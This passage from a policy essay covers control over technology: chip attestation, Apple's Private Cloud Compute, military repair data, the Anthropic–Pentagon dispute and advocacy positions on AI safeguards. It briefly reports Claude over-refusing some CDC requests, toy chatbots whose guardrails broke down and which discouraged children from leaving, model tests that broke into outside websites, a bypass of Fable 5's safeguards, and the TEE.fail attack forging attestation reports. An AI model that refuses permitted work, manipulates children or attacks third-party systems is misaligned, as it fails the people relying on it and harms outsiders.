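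In July 2026, Beijing denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has an obvious interest in opposing the bills, but buyers in other countries may also be suspicious, because they cannot easily check that a chip built to report its location does nothing else. Some may prefer a Chinese supplier, though its chips would be just as hard to inspect.

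### Servers that report to a phone

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Ordinary encryption protects a request on its way to a server, but the server has to decrypt it to answer, and the company that runs the server could then read or keep it. Apple's design is meant to prevent even Apple from doing so:

1. Apple publishes the measurement of each version of the server software in a log that anyone can read. Entries can be added but not removed without leaving evidence.
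2. When a user makes a request, her phone obtains signed reports from several servers. Each report contains the measurement of the server's software and a public key.
3. The phone checks the signatures and looks for the measurements in the log. It rejects any server whose software is not listed.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has accepted can read it.
5. Another company relays the request and hides the phone's internet address, so Apple cannot easily direct one person's requests to a particular server.
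6. A server decrypts the request, answers it and deletes the data.

If Apple secretly installed a version that saved conversations, its measurement would be different. Phones would not use that version unless Apple listed it in the log, which would risk discovery. Researchers can run the published software on a Mac, and Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

The user still has to trust Apple in several ways. Apple makes the server's chip, certifies its key and writes the phone software that checks the report, so it could issue an update that skips the check. Apple publishes the source code of only some components. It also allows itself up to 90 days to release each version of the software after logging it, so a phone may rely on a version that no outsider has examined. A matching measurement identifies the software but does not show that it is free of bugs.

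Physical attacks are another weakness, because the company the user wants protection from has physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack on the protected modes of Intel and AMD server processors. With less than $1,000 of equipment connected between a processor and its memory, they extracted attestation keys and could forge reports, including for systems that use Nvidia's AI chips. They did not attack Apple's chips. Apple says it photographs its servers' components in high resolution before sealing the servers, with an outside observer monitoring the process, but users also have to trust Apple's account of this.

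Meta announced a similar service for WhatsApp in April 2025, and Google introduced Private AI Compute that November. Such services also make one kind of safeguard harder to apply, because a provider that cannot read conversations cannot review an account for repeated attempts to break into other people's systems. The provider could run a filter inside the attested software, but anything the filter reported back would reduce the privacy the service promises. This limitation matters little when a model only summarizes messages, but it becomes much more important if the model can write a working attack.

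### The objections of 2002, applied to data centres

| Use of attestation | Who receives the report | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's tracking of its own chips | The owner | Thieves |
| Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia and the cloud company, which can show it to BIS | The cloud company |
| Location checks under the Chip Security Act, if the Commerce Department chooses them | Probably the exporter, which must report diversion | The foreign buyer |
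| Foster's planned licences | Whoever checks the licence | Anyone who runs an advanced chip |
| Private Cloud Compute | The user's phone | Apple |

Adam Back warned that outside pressure could change how a company used such a system, and the chip proposals support that warning more than Palladium ever did. Nvidia made an optional service mandatory for some customers in less than a year. The Senate bill, as summarized in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, would also have the Commerce Department study "workload verification", which means checking what a chip is computing. Customers' work is secret far more often than a data centre's location is. The department could require workload verification within two years of finishing the study.

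Critics also revived the worry that attackers can exploit a security feature. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that built-in location checks would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that use the chips. The danger depends on what the mechanism can do. An attacker who takes over a service that only reads signed answers learns where the chips are, but one who takes over a kill switch could shut down data centres in many countries at once. The bill's supporters are therefore right to leave kill switches out, and Foster's licences would need a much stronger justification than location checks.

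Dependence on the maker is a problem because Nvidia both certifies the chips and runs the service that checks them, as Apple does for its servers. Fleet Intelligence also collects more than a location check needs, including how heavily a customer uses its chips, which a supplier could use when negotiating prices. An independent body could run the location servers and receive only the signed answer and the time it took.

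Other objections are weaker than in 2002. Schoen and Anderson worried about people who did not understand what their PCs reported and could not bargain with Microsoft. A data centre has engineers who can monitor its network traffic and lawyers who read export licences. The Free Software Foundation made a similar distinction when it limited its clause against locked devices mainly to household products. But a small cloud company in Malaysia has little bargaining power against Nvidia, and its customers have no part in the negotiation.

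Owner override, Schoen's proposal to let owners choose what their machines report, would not work well for either use, because both kinds of report are meant to protect other people from the owner. With an override, a smuggler could have a computer in Singapore sign the answers for a chip in Shenzhen. Apple, which owns its servers, could make them report that they were running the published software while they ran something else.

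A data centre's owner could still have some choice without being able to falsify reports. The owner could see each report before sending it, and could refuse to send one by accepting an unannounced inspection instead. The March text of the Chip Security Act allows both audits and location checks, but it lets the Commerce Department, not the owner, choose between them.

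## When the customer is the state: military repair and the Anthropic dispute (2025–2026)

Nvidia can dictate terms to a small cloud company in Malaysia. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is a much more powerful customer and can ask Congress to change the law if it dislikes a supplier's terms. Yet its mechanics cannot repair some of its equipment, and in 2026 it failed to persuade Anthropic to drop two restrictions on the department's use of Claude.

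### Equipment that soldiers cannot repair

A mechanic needs technical data, such as drawings, manuals and parts lists, to repair or copy a part. According to the military news site Task & Purpose, the Pentagon routinely bought complete sets of this data until the early 1990s, which allowed it to do repairs with its own staff or invite other companies to bid for the work. This began to change under President Clinton, whose administration encouraged defence companies to merge.

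Lexington Institute's *Beware the Pentagon's "Right to Repair" Crusade* explains that what the military services may now do with technical data depends largely on who paid to develop the part. If the government paid for everything, its rights are unlimited. If the company paid, the government generally may not give the drawings to another manufacturer. If both paid, the government can usually share the data, but only for its own purposes. The two sides settle these rights part by part, and the Pentagon's handbook calls the result "Swiss cheese". A mechanic may have full drawings for a pump and none for the valve beside it. Even unlimited rights are of little use if the contract did not require the company to deliver the drawings.

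Companies have a strong reason to keep the data. *The Right to Repair for the United States Military*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, says maintenance can make up 70 percent of a programme's total cost. It adds that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has found contractors bidding low in order to profit from maintenance later. If maintenance accounts for $70 billion of a $100 billion programme, a company that cuts 10 percent from the other $30 billion to win the contract gives up $3 billion. It can recover the money by charging about 4 percent more for maintenance, provided nobody else can do the work.

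CSIS's *Who Controls the Wrench* quotes an example from Army Secretary Dan Driscoll. A vendor charged $14,000 for a replacement part. Driscoll's team scanned the part, worked out how to make it and within 43 days had printed a prototype for $3,000. The comparison may overstate the savings, because a vendor's price also has to cover testing and liability. In another case, cited in Goodlede's *'Right to repair' bill could free contractors' grip on military* (2026), the military paid $47,000 for a $15 repair. The Army has said that a control knob on a Black Hawk helicopter's screen had broken and the manufacturer would supply only a whole new assembly.

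Repair delays can matter more than money. A first-hand account published by the Atlantic Council, a think tank, describes technicians who were barred by contract from making repairs they needed. Their units had to wait for a company representative or call a hotline, and often shipped the equipment back to the manufacturer. In July 2026 the second-ranking officer of the Marine Corps wrote that limits on repair data were causing "significant" issues, according to Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines 'significant' issues* (2026).

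### Repair in two defence bills

In 2025 the House and the Senate both put repair provisions in their versions of the defence bill for 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, sponsored a version that would have required contractors to supply manuals, drawings and parts lists. In a letter to the contractors' trade association, Warren called its objections "unproven conjectures". The contractors' lobbying succeeded, and Congress left the provisions out of the final bill that December.

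The Army then reviewed its contracts to find where missing data was preventing field repairs. It planned narrower proposals for particular kinds of equipment, which would not transfer any intellectual property, 19FortyFive reported. In Congress, Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, added a broader repair amendment to the 2027 bill. The House Armed Services Committee approved the bill on 4 June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Congress had still not passed the final bill in early December, so the amendment could still be dropped, as the 2026 provisions were.

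ITIF's *Defense Right-to-Repair Proposals Shouldn't Compromise IP, Innovation, or Safety* (2025) argues that companies should keep designs they developed with their own money, many of which they also use in commercial products. This is a good objection to rewriting old contracts, since the government would be taking data it had not bought, but a weaker one to new contracts, because bidders can include the data in their price. Rowe and Kearby, in *Trade Secrecy and the Government's Right To Repair*, point out that trade-secret law already allows companies to disclose data under controlled conditions.

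An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2025) instead blames slow repairs on shortages of spare parts and mechanics and on repeatedly postponed maintenance, citing a GAO report that found these problems. They are real, but missing data can contribute to a shortage of parts if only one company can make them. Industry groups have proposed charging the military each time it consults a company's technical library, according to Know The Tech's *Military Contractors Fight Right-to-Repair Mandate Over Data Access Concerns*. That could work for rare repairs, though the company would still control the price.

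### Anthropic's two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts what followed. The military's terms already permitted offensive cyber operations and some uses that Anthropic's ordinary terms forbade. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the remaining restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

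Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each refusal. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated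 Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws.

On 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, emailed Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin took the email as evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage. The government argued that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish Anthropic for its public statements. The email also fits a simpler explanation, that Hegseth was using the designation as leverage.

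### Whether Anthropic could reach a deployed model

Michael had justified the designation partly by warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic's witnesses testified that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems, and cannot see what users ask it. The government offered nothing to contradict them. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before installing. Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in the contract, and the company could not detect a breach of them.

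On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk of new versions. The government's lawyers eventually said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

The concern about new versions is more serious. The Pentagon can keep an old model, as an HP customer can decline an update, but it will want better ones, and Anthropic trains each of them. At a hearing in July, government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them like hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Trained refusals had also interfered with government work in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease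 Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the incident is not evidence of sabotage. Lin also noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so replacing it with a competitor's would not remove the danger.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had given the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review designations under one of the laws. On 26 March Lin suspended the designation under the other law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing, which remained in force. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during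 a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts' final rulings were also opposed.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, from the 2011 defence bill | A 2018 act on supply-chain security |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
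| Does motive matter? | Yes, and nothing suggested that Anthropic planned sabotage | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | A chance afterwards was enough |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

The difference between the laws partly explains the courts' disagreement. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts also drew opposite conclusions about why the Pentagon had acted, which the wording of the two laws cannot explain.

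Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, had a sensible reason for ignoring motive. If a model refuses an order in battle, the soldiers are in the same danger whether or not its developer meant well. But his reading of the law is very broad, because every AI developer shapes its model's behaviour through training. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive acts such as sabotage, not a supplier's open insistence on its terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

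Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to buy Claude. Lin left it free to end the relationship by ordinary means, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Axios expected the government to appeal her judgment (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The government had already appealed the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

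### Who should decide what the military does with a model

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Katsas as likewise writing that the President and the Secretary must balance the risks. The argument has force, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Another company could use the same freedom to obstruct a war that Congress had authorized. According to Michael, Anthropic said in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its restrictions. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander could reasonably see such a call as asking for permission.

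In February a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reported. If so, the restrictions would have had little effect on its ordinary use, and the quarrel was mainly about who would decide the doubtful cases. Amodei's worry about outdated surveillance law is an argument for a new law, which would bind every supplier. One company's refusal gives the public little protection if a competitor accepts the work, and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement.

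Hardly anyone disputes that a company may turn down military work. Even Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the Pentagon in court, accepts this. He objects when a company takes the work and then reserves control over lawful uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). But Anthropic stated its restrictions in the contract and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon never tried to use the Defense Production Act, so no court decided whether the government can force a developer to remove such restrictions.

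The Pentagon could also switch suppliers, and by June 2026 it had completed about two-thirds of the move, according to MeriTalk. The remaining dispute was over whether it could stop other companies from buying Claude. Katsas pointed out that contractors build Claude into products for the military, and that checking every use would be slow and uncertain. That is a fair reason to keep Claude out of military systems, but it does not justify forbidding a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude for payroll. The government's lawyers also conceded that Hegseth's order to contractors had no basis in any statute.

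EFF, which has spent decades opposing sellers' restrictions, joined free-speech groups in a brief supporting Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting the company. They could all support a seller's right to refuse without thinking its restrictions were wise.

### Withheld drawings and withheld uses

In both disputes, the military had bought a product and found that the supplier still controlled part of what the product could do. But restrictions on repair data mainly protect a contractor's income and designs. Anthropic's restrictions put its own income at risk, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Anthropic defended the restrictions as protection for people outside the contract, such as Americans whom the government might watch.

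The Pentagon can usually settle a dispute over drawings with money. It can buy them at the start, when several companies are competing for the contract, and is partly to blame if it doesn't. Anthropic refused on principle, so a higher price might not have changed its mind. A mechanic can also learn how a part works from drawings, but the Pentagon could not learn everything Claude will refuse to do from any file Anthropic could hand over.

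The military also depends more on the makers of its equipment than on Anthropic. A helicopter may fly for decades, and only one company may have the drawings for its parts, but the Pentagon replaced most of its Anthropic systems within months. The case for compelling a supplier is therefore stronger for repair data than for AI. Yet Congress did not force contractors to hand over repair data, while Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from its customers. The two cases would become more alike if the military built weapons around one company's model and could no longer replace it easily.

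### When the government withdraws a model

The government itself has also restricted AI models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw them. Customers regained access on 1 July. Lawfare described the episode in an October 2026 article, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System".

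The Pentagon had complained that Anthropic restricted Claude too much, while the Commerce Department acted because someone had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The two positions are compatible, since a government can want few limits on its own use of a model and strict limits on everyone else's. In both cases, officials wanted to make the final decision themselves.

A short withdrawal may be reasonable if a newly discovered flaw could help criminals attack other people. But Anthropic's customers lost the models because of an export-control decision that neither they nor the company had made, and they had no hearing at which to object. A customer would also have had trouble challenging the decision in court, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review. The Pentagon was better protected against a sudden loss because it had copies of Claude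 on its own systems.

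## Who wants limits on AI loosened, and who wants them kept (2023–2026)

Within a week of the June withdrawal, EFF compared the export controls on Anthropic's models with the US export controls on encryption software that it had fought in the 1990s, when courts accepted that code is speech. It argued that people need access to such tools to speak freely, and that other models with similar hacking abilities faced no controls. In March, EFF had defended Anthropic's right to keep its restrictions on military use, saying that making a company rewrite its code without guardrails means "compelling different expression".

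Both positions protect people from the government, so they are easy to combine. They would be harder to combine if a legislature tried to do for AI users what Oregon did for phone owners. A law requiring developers to switch off a safeguard on request would force them to change their models, and they could use EFF's own argument against it. Schoen meant owner override for a computer on the user's desk, but most people use AI models that run on someone else's computer.

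### The older campaigners

EFF generally wants lawmakers to look at who uses AI and how, and to write rules for specific harms. EFF (2023) did not accept "the notion that AI regulation is needed to avoid catastrophe". It has since become more open to state action. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a study of how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI* (Alajaji, Noble and colleagues, 2026) welcomed the order as the start of a "much-needed dialogue".

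Two months later, *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) criticized developers for testing advanced models on internet-connected systems without basic precautions. The tests led to break-ins at other organizations' websites, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the Australian healthcare system's site. The developers noticed most of the incidents only long afterwards. The criticism fits EFF's older views because it concerns what developers do with their own models and would not limit what a user may ask.

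The Free Software Foundation wants the user to have control. In April 2026 it condemned "Responsible AI" licences, which forbid using a model for listed harmful purposes. In a summary reproduced in *RAIL* (wxie, 2026), it called any licence that denies users their freedom "nonfree and unethical". According to Slashdot, it also argued that such terms keep people from using a program for the common good. In March it had asked Anthropic to give users its models, training settings and source code, because the training data included a book whose free licence requires derivative works to stay free (TagTeam, *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License*, 2026). However, FOSS Force quotes the Foundation's view that using a nonfree program trained on private medical records "could be ethically excusable" if it helps to diagnose disease.

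Newsom's order also asked whether California should require a kill switch, an emergency shutoff for the most capable models. Hall (2026), in *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches*, reports that Greg Farough, the Foundation's campaigns manager, objected to leaving the switch with the companies, though not to the switch itself, and did not trust even an independent organization to verify it. Hall takes him to mean that only the person using the software should be able to activate it. A switch controlled by the user would help someone whose AI agent starts deleting her files, but a burglar using a model to break into a bank would not activate it. In November Newsom presented the expert panel's recommendations on catastrophic risks and promoted the kill switch, according to Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

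Doctorow has focused on AI in the workplace. In a December 2025 speech, he criticized employers who turn workers into "reverse centaurs", people who assist machines, and he opposed extending copyright to stop AI training. The repair company iFixit complained in 2024 that Anthropic's web crawler had visited its site about a million times in a day. In these complaints, neither objected to what a model refuses to do. Consumer Reports, which supported repair laws, tested six voice-cloning services in 2025 and reported that four did too little to stop customers from copying a person's voice without permission.

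### PIRG, tractors and a talking bear

US PIRG, a consumer group, is one of the main campaigners for repair laws. It counted more than 50 repair bills in 22 states in 2026, according to Techdirt. It also publishes an annual report on dangerous toys, and in November 2025 it warned about toys with built-in chatbots.

PIRG's testers examined four AI toys, including Kumma, a plush bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. Combs (2025) reports that Kumma explained in detail how to light a match and sometimes discussed sexual topics for more than ten minutes. PIRG's report, quoted by FlowingData (2025), said that the toys' guardrails varied in effectiveness and could "break down entirely". Two toys sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving.

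OpenAI then suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling the bear for a while and made changes. By December the bear was on sale again, and PIRG found that it no longer taught children to light matches, as Ars Technica reported in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

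PIRG therefore wants makers to give up some control over tractors and to exercise more over toys. These demands are consistent because PIRG is asking makers in both cases to serve the people who buy and use their products. A farmer chooses to replace a sensor and soon finds out whether the repair worked, whereas a child has not chosen the AI model in a toy bear. Teresa Murray, a co-author of the toy report, told ConsumerAffairs in *AI toys found making disturbing comments to kids, report warns* that parents notice at once if a toy breaks but can miss a bad conversation. The toy report also criticized toys for offering parents little or no control, which is similar to the complaint about tractors.

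The remedy is harder to reconcile with the repair campaign. PIRG's warning worked quickly because OpenAI could cut off a company whose product ran on its model. The same power could silence bears that families had already bought, much as Amazon removed *1984* from its customers' Kindles. A parent who wanted to put a stricter model in the bear would need access to its software, but repair laws mostly help people restore a product to its original condition. The toy report and the repair bills also leave open whether an adult should be free to remove the safeguards from a model she uses herself.

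### A right to compute

Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), passed in April, derives a right to own and use computing tools from the state constitution's protection of property and free expression. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), the government may restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if it can show that the restriction is necessary and goes no further than a "compelling government interest" requires. Courts call this test strict scrutiny, and it is the hardest for a government to pass.

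Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) defines a compelling interest as an interest of the highest order in protecting the public that less restrictive means cannot achieve. BillTrack50 gives public safety, preventing fraud and protecting minors from harmful synthetic content as examples, and adds that the act does not affect intellectual property or federal law. Section 1201 therefore still applies in Montana. Where AI controls critical infrastructure, such as a power station, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires the operator to write a risk policy, but only after putting the system into use.

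The Montana act restrains only the government. It gives a Montanan no claim against Anthropic if Claude refuses her request, or against HP if it blocks her ink. She would have an argument if the state tried to stop her from running an open-weight model at home. Owners of large computing facilities may gain more than she does. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* notes that the act's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, had earlier passed a law protecting Bitcoin miners. Legislators in New Hampshire proposed a similar constitutional amendment in 2025.

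### Developers, investors and safety groups

AI companies disagree mainly about what governments may demand of them. Shortly before the June withdrawal, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model that poses unacceptable risks. *Did Anthropic Ask For This?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage and argues that Anthropic had directly asked for what happened. That is only partly fair, because Amodei wanted the power limited to four risks, informed by outside assessments and protected against arbitrary use, whereas EFF complained that the order had no clear standards.

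Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, writers at two groups that favour light regulation, warned that unexplained export controls would make companies delay new models, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter from DeepLearning.AI, objected that both the government and Anthropic had shown they could restrict what others do with advanced models. It predicted that businesses and countries would look harder for AI that nobody else could shut off.

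Investors and AI companies have funded political groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. In 2025 the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws and started with more than $100 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour safety rules. The two groups disagree about how much power the government should have over developers, so a win for either would do little for a user who wants a safeguard removed.

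AI safety organizations want governments to restrain developers more firmly. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it. These groups usually want strong safeguards too, but they do not trust a company to decide alone whether its safeguards are good enough.

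### Parents and the users of GPT-4o

In January 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, published a model law for chatbots. More than 70 organizations endorsed it, including groups founded by bereaved parents, according to EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026). EPIC compares a harmful chatbot to a faulty airbag, for which the manufacturer has to pay. The model law would also restrict using conversations for advertising and keep chatbots from posing as qualified doctors or lawyers.

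OpenAI faced opposing pressure over GPT-4o. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued the company, alleging that the model had encouraged their son's suicide. The same month OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT, and many users demanded GPT-4o back. OpenAI restored it for paying customers, then withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users had described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist and called its successors "cold". The study did not support the claim that the newer models had lost their empathy.

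*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that some users protested mainly because they had built their work around GPT-4o, and others because they had become attached to it. Losing the choice of model turned individual complaints into a protest about fairness and autonomy. OpenAI had also begun passing some emotional conversations from GPT-4o to a stricter model in September 2025, so part of the dispute was about a safeguard. People who rely on a model can reasonably ask for notice and a way to keep working. But attachment makes their wishes harder to interpret, because users may defend a model partly because it flatters them.

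| Group | What it wants controlled | By whom | Whom it aims to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | Harmful uses of AI, especially by governments | Legislatures and courts | Users and people under surveillance |
| Free Software Foundation | The software and any kill switch | Each user | Users |
| US PIRG | What AI toys tell children | Makers, with more control for parents | Children and parents |
| Right-to-compute sponsors | Government limits on computing | Courts | Owners and users of computers |
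| Anthropic | Release of dangerous models | Government, with outside assessors | People exposed to the risks |
| Leading the Future | State regulation of AI | Congress | AI companies and, it says, the economy |
| Child-safety groups | Chatbots' treatment of minors | Legislatures and courts | Children |
| AI safety organizations | Development of the most capable models | Governments | The public |
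| GPT-4o protesters | Withdrawal of a model | Its users | Themselves |

### Allies on access, opponents on safeguards

Groups that disagree about safeguards can still agree that outsiders should be able to study AI. The researchers' petition to the Copyright Office brought together hackers, universities and the Justice Department's computer-crime section. A similar alliance formed later, when Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon alleged that Perplexity violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by entering customers' accounts without authorization.

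Mozilla, the browser maker, and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, supported Perplexity in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026). In a separate brief, described in the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned that Amazon's reading of the law would chill journalism and research. According to EFF, the Ninth Circuit found in August that Perplexity was unlikely to be liable, because the assistant "is a tool, not a person" and its users operate it.

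EleutherAI is part of such an alliance, but its researchers also helped write "Deep Ignorance", a study of how to keep dangerous biology out of an open-weight model. A group can want outsiders to have access to a model and also want some of the model's limits to survive anything those outsiders do to it.

People disagree about whether a chatbot is a tool or a product. If it is a tool, its user is largely responsible for what she does with it and has a good claim to adjust it. EPIC's coalition treats it as a product, whose developer may have to pay for injuries and so has a reason to keep safeguards on. A compromise could make the developer liable for the model as supplied and an adult user responsible for the safeguards she removes. But this would not protect a stranger she harms or a child who uses her account.

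Child-safety bills have divided groups that once worked together. Public Knowledge, which supported the free-speech challenge to section 1201, warned in *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* that well-meant rules might do harm. Mullin (2026) set out EFF's objections to the federal CHATBOT Act in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. Writing for the free-speech group FIRE, Coleman (2026) opposed both that bill and the GUARD Act in *Senate's Rush to Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody*, and criticized a Florida plan that would in effect make adults identify themselves before using a chatbot. EFF and FIRE had both supported Anthropic's right to keep its guardrails, so they object more to the state requiring limits than to companies choosing them.

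### What the public says

Polls show support for both personal control over AI and rules for its safety. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether they would like more control over how AI is used in their lives, and about six in ten said yes. That spring, Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI quickly with fewer rules. Eighty percent preferred the rules.

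These answers are compatible, because someone may want both more say over the AI her employer uses and strict limits on what a criminal can get from a chatbot. Neither question was about whether the company or the user should decide what a model refuses, so the polls are weak evidence that the public supports either side of that dispute.

### What farmers had

Farmers who fought for the right to repair their equipment shared a trade and already had organizations representing them. Techdirt quotes Aaron Lehman, president of the Iowa Farmers Union, as saying, "Farmers have been fixing their own equipment as long as they have been farming". AI users, by contrast, include novelists, pupils and network administrators, who run into different refusals and may never hear about each other's.

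The GPT-4o protesters were numerous. OpenAI said about 0.1 percent of its users still chose the model each day, probably several hundred thousand people, which is more than the class in the farmers' suit against Deere. But they had little else in common. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted more than 57,000 posts from the movement by theme. About 30 percent dealt with people's experiences of GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI, and fewer than 10 percent with users' rights and the governance of AI.

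Farmers could also show their losses easily, whereas a user who meets a needless refusal usually loses a few minutes and often cannot prove that the refusal was needless. People who want stronger safeguards also have trouble proving harm. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found little scientific evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, though a growing number of studies link chatbot use with such harm. But a bereaved parent who testifies can hold a legislator's attention without statistics, while a novelist has no comparable story to tell about a model that would not write a villain.

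The GPT-4o protesters' demand was almost as specific as the repairers', and OpenAI met it for a few months. The demand for "fewer refusals" is much vaguer, and a legislature could not easily write it into law without saying which refusals should stay.

Security professionals most resemble the farmers. They share a trade, they can measure how much a misfiring filter harms their work, and some of them signed an open letter against the June export controls. They also have a specific demand, access to the best models for defensive work, which developers have begun to grant through verified-access programmes. This access helps them, but it also gives them less reason to start a wider campaign, which they are better placed to lead than any other users.
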